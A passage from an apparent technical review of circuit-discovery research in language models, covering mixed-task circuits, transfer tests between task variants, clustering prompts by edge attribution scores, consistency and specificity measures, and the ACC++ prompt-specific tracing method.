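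That result follows largely from how the method averages. If an edge has an average score of s₁ on one task and s₂ on the other, its average score in an even mixture is

(s₁ + s₂) / 2

An edge that scores 10 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 5 in the mixture, still far above the many edges that score close to 0 on both. An average can't exceed the larger of its two parts, so an edge that ranks high in the mixture must score high on at least one task. It is therefore unsurprising that most of the edges were not new. The finding that 5% of the edges is enough for both mechanisms is more informative.

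Faithfulness can't show whether a cluster mixes two mechanisms, because it only measures whether a circuit is sufficient, and a circuit that contains both mechanisms is sufficient for prompts that use either one. Even if the circuit for cluster 475 had a faithfulness of 0.9, we couldn't tell from that whether each sample uses both routes to "to" or whether the cluster contains two kinds of samples.

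Rai and colleagues also varied the proportions of the two kinds of prompt. In GPT-2, a circuit found on a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated indirect-object circuit when only 30% of the prompts were about indirect objects. At 40%, it matched the dedicated circuit. A text cluster in which a third of the samples don't belong could therefore still give a circuit that appears faithful on all of them. A mechanism used by one sample in 20 is more likely to be left out of the circuit, because averaging divides the scores of its edges by 20 unless other samples use them too.

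With EAP-IG, the mixed circuits worked on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair, with no score below 0.46. Ablating the edges one at a time, which Rai and colleagues could do only for GPT-2, gave the same pattern. With simple attribution patching, two of nine combinations were exceptions. In one, the mixed circuit in Llama scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. Anyone who tested that circuit on mixed prompts would see an average of about 0.4 and might conclude that it was a mediocre circuit for one behavior, when it was a decent circuit for only the addition half of the data.

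The tasks also aren't as separate as the example of addition and entity binding suggests. With EAP-IG, when single-task circuits were tested on the other task, seven of the 20 scores were 0.34 or higher. The highest was 0.55, for Llama's sequence circuit on addition. Some of the components in the mixed circuits are probably shared between tasks.

### Transfer between versions of a task

A single templated task might contain several mechanisms. This is a more practical worry than mixing addition with entity binding, which few researchers would do by accident. To test for it, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some changed the wording or the order of the names, and others included more people, more boxes or a third number to add. They then compared pairs that differed in only one of these respects.

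For variants i and j, write f(Cᵢ, j) for the faithfulness on variant j of the circuit found on variant i. The shortfall is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, j) − f(Cᵢ, j)

The shortfall is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the variant's own. Some shortfall is likely by chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of the same test set, compared the circuit's scores on them, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that 95% of these comparisons stayed below, typically about 0.06. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than both variants' noise floors.

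| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Fails both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%, transferred in both directions, though sequence completion transferred every time. The low rate casts doubt on the assumption that a templated task has one mechanism, but 32% is a poor estimate for templated tasks in general because about three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, and these overlap heavily. For example, asking about each of eight positions in a list gives 28 pairs per model from eight circuits.

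The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two partly overlap. It's also possible that some prompts produce better circuits. In GPT-2, the circuit for indirect-object sentences with an extra filler sentence scored 0.56 on its own variant. A second circuit, from sentences without the filler in which the giver's name comes first, scored 0.89 on the same prompts. Separate mechanisms wouldn't explain why the second circuit did better. More likely, the prompts with the filler gave a poor ranking of the edges, which could also explain why their circuit did badly elsewhere.

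The seven pairs that fail both ways are better evidence. In all three models, one such pair compares indirect-object sentences about named people with sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on the names, against 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The mechanisms plausibly differ here. The letter prompts end in "Person", which has already appeared several times followed by a letter, so induction could help in a way it can't with names.

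Another three pairs involve questions about the last of eight items in a list. In Qwen, the circuit for the third item scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93, a gap much too large to be noise. But some of the failures that put a pair in this group are small. The circuit for the eighth item scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, while the fourth item's own circuit scored 0.98. This counts as a failure because the gap is larger than the noise floor of 0.053.

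The noise floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58% of their combined edges. For pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction, the median overlap was 45%, so much of the structural difference would appear even if the task were the same.

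Researchers therefore can't safely assume that a templated task has a single mechanism, and the assumption is probably wrong for indirect objects once letters replace names. It's much less clear how often it fails in the datasets researchers normally use, because these variants deliberately go beyond the usual templates.

### Why transfer is a better test than overlap

Bayat Makou and colleagues used transfer tests to argue that their structurally different copying circuits did the same thing. Because the tests might have missed a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must find an earlier copy of a token and repeat whatever followed it, and after another it must ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. Unlike the copying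 circuits, the circuits from these models differed in function as well as structure. So transfer tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least when the mechanisms differ as much as copying and memory.

The result depends on how researchers run the circuit. Some keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A gain that large could easily make a circuit seem to transfer when it doesn't.

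Low overlap between two clusters' circuits is weak evidence that the clusters use different mechanisms, because one set of prompts can have many circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits with a penalty for reusing edges from those already found. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With everything outside it set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both.

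It is less clear that the full model uses both circuits. Chen and colleagues argue that such alternatives coexist during normal operation and aren't just backups. But when they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The second circuit may need some of the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it may work only when the rest of the model is inactive, which would make it partly a product of the search.

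### Clustering prompts by their edges

Data-driven Circuit Discovery adds a grouping step before the circuit search. Rai and colleagues leave open how to form the groups, and test one way of doing it:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. Rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total. Replace these scores with 1 and all the others with 0.
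3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, to reduce each vector to 20 numbers.
4. Run k-means on the results.
5. Find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

Suppose a prompt has four edges with scores of 60, −30, 9.5 and 0.5. The absolute values add up to 100 and the first three account for 99.5, so the vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). Step 2 stops a few very large scores from dominating the comparison. It also discards the signs, so two prompts can have identical vectors even if an edge improves the model's prediction on one and worsens it on the other.

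These vectors require a counterfactual for every prompt, unlike the indirect-effect vectors that Marks and colleagues used on the Pile, so the method would be hard to apply to ordinary text without changes.

For mixtures of several tasks, Rai and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the clusters fit the data with how tightly the same number of clusters would fit random points spread over the same range. As a control, they divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group.

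### Clusters against random groups

The clusters separated the tasks perfectly in all three models. In GPT-2, the mixed dataset formed seven clusters, three with only sequence prompts and four with only indirect-object prompts. Circuits from the sequence clusters were faithful on sequence prompts but had faithfulness close to zero on almost all the indirect-object prompts, and the reverse was true of circuits from the other four clusters. Circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

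But random groups are an easy control to beat. Addition problems and sentences about boxes are worded so differently that a program that counted words could probably tell them apart. Clustering the prompts by their wording would have been a harder comparison, but Rai and colleagues don't report one. The GPT-2 result is a little more impressive than the others because both tasks mostly have names as answers, so the method wasn't just sorting by the kind of answer.

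Variants of the same task are a harder case. For the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transfers to the other, 100% of the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. Rai and colleagues then checked whether the clusters' circuits divided the variants in the same way. Four pairs showed a clear two-block pattern, with different circuits covering different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker, lopsided version. The random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven pairs.

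Four against two is a small difference. If clustering and random splitting were equally likely to produce a boundary, and the cases were independent, clustering would still lead by at least this much about 30% of the time. Also, no numerical rule defines a boundary, so the count depends on how someone interprets the scores.

For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random splitting. This isn't a failure for 43 of them, because their circuits transfer both ways and there is no boundary to find. It's more of a problem for the 86 pairs whose circuits transfer in only one direction, where there should be some asymmetry if the difference lies in the model's mechanisms.

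Clusters can also be tidy without separating mechanisms. In Llama, circuits transferred between all the sequence variants, yet clustering put 199 of the 200 prompts from the simplest variant into a separate cluster. The edge scores evidently reflect some feature of the prompts' form that has little effect on which circuit works. This is a concern for the text clusters because researchers judged most of them by reading them, without transfer tests that could correct a false impression.

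The number of clusters is another weak point. Within tasks, Rai and colleagues set it to the known number of variants because the gap statistic split the data too finely, typically choosing ten clusters for mixtures of two or three variants. They say the results show what clustering can recover when the number is right, but nobody knows the right number for ordinary text.

The clusters and their circuits come from the same edge scores. The test isn't completely circular, because faithfulness is measured by running the circuit. But if EAP-IG systematically underrates some edges, it will distort both the clusters and the circuits, and an apparent difference between mechanisms could be a difference in where EAP-IG makes errors.

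Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with RelP, the more recent estimate that Arora and colleagues used for neurons. When circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Changing the scoring method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. It is an open question whether clusters based on RelP would match those based on EAP-IG.

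### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani mainly aimed to measure consistency and specificity, two properties of a circuit that faithfulness does not measure. A circuit is consistent if different examples of a task use mostly the same parts of the model. It is specific if those parts matter more for that task than for others. They tested six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science exam questions, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

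For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the share of an average example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy on that task. They then did the same with the circuits of the five other tasks and subtracted the average fall. With EAP-IG, the results were:

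| Units | Median reuse | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are stable but barely specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which probably do general work that most predictions need. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but describe few of its examples well. There are exceptions, since removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects had no effect on the model's accuracy at that task.

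Li and Subramani repeated the test with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. The circuits for clusters 382 and 475 also consist of SAE features, averaged over many samples. If the result also holds in Pythia-70M, many of the features that matter for one sample won't appear in the cluster's circuit.

Low reuse doesn't necessarily mean that a task contains many mechanisms. A model could apply one procedure to every list and still use a different feature for each number, as the circuit for cluster 382 suggests. The two measures would still be useful for text clusters because neither requires knowing the mechanisms in advance. A researcher could check whether samples reuse more features from their own cluster than from other clusters, and whether removing a cluster's circuit does more damage inside that cluster than outside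 it.

### A circuit for every prompt

Another option is to find a circuit for each prompt and then cluster the circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++, which needs one run of the model per prompt and no counterfactual.

ACC++ explains why attention heads attend where they do. Before normalization, the score that determines how much a head attends from token d to token s is

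score = xᵈ · Ωxˢ

Here xᵈ and xˢ are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens, and Ω is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each vector is a sum of outputs from earlier components. A singular value decomposition of Ω also splits the score into separate channels, each with its own pair of directions. A signal is one earlier component's contribution to the score through one channel. ACC++ removes the most important signals one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts with components that directly affect the answer and works backward.

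Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect-object prompts and grouped the circuits that shared many signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name comes first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"). In Pythia-160M, they instead formed more and smaller clusters, which followed the wording of the sentence.

In both clusters, GPT-2 uses the same head to copy the recipient's name to the output, but the head receives different signals. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark the name as the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, that signal can't identify the name, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model generated these descriptions. In a separate test, they fit 63% of the signals in GPT-2 better than chance, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

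This helps explain a result from Rai and colleagues. In GPT-2, the circuit they found on sentences with the recipient second scored 0.55 on sentences with the recipient first, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on the recipient-first sentences themselves. If the model sends different signals along the same edges, a circuit made of whole edges can work for both sentence types. Whether these are one mechanism or two then depends on whether one compares the edges or the signals they carry. A transfer test on whole edges would not detect the difference that Franco and colleagues found.

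The signals also reflect features of the text that have little to do with the task. When Franco and colleagues gave a multilingual model the same sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Clusters of ordinary text could split in the same way, separating French lists from English ones even if the model continues both by the same steps.

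ACC++ looks well suited to ordinary text because any sample has an answer token to start tracing from, and the method doesn't need aligned positions or a contrasting prompt. But Franco and colleagues applied it only to constructed prompts. It can show that an MLP block supplied a signal but doesn't trace what caused the block to do so, which is a significant limitation.
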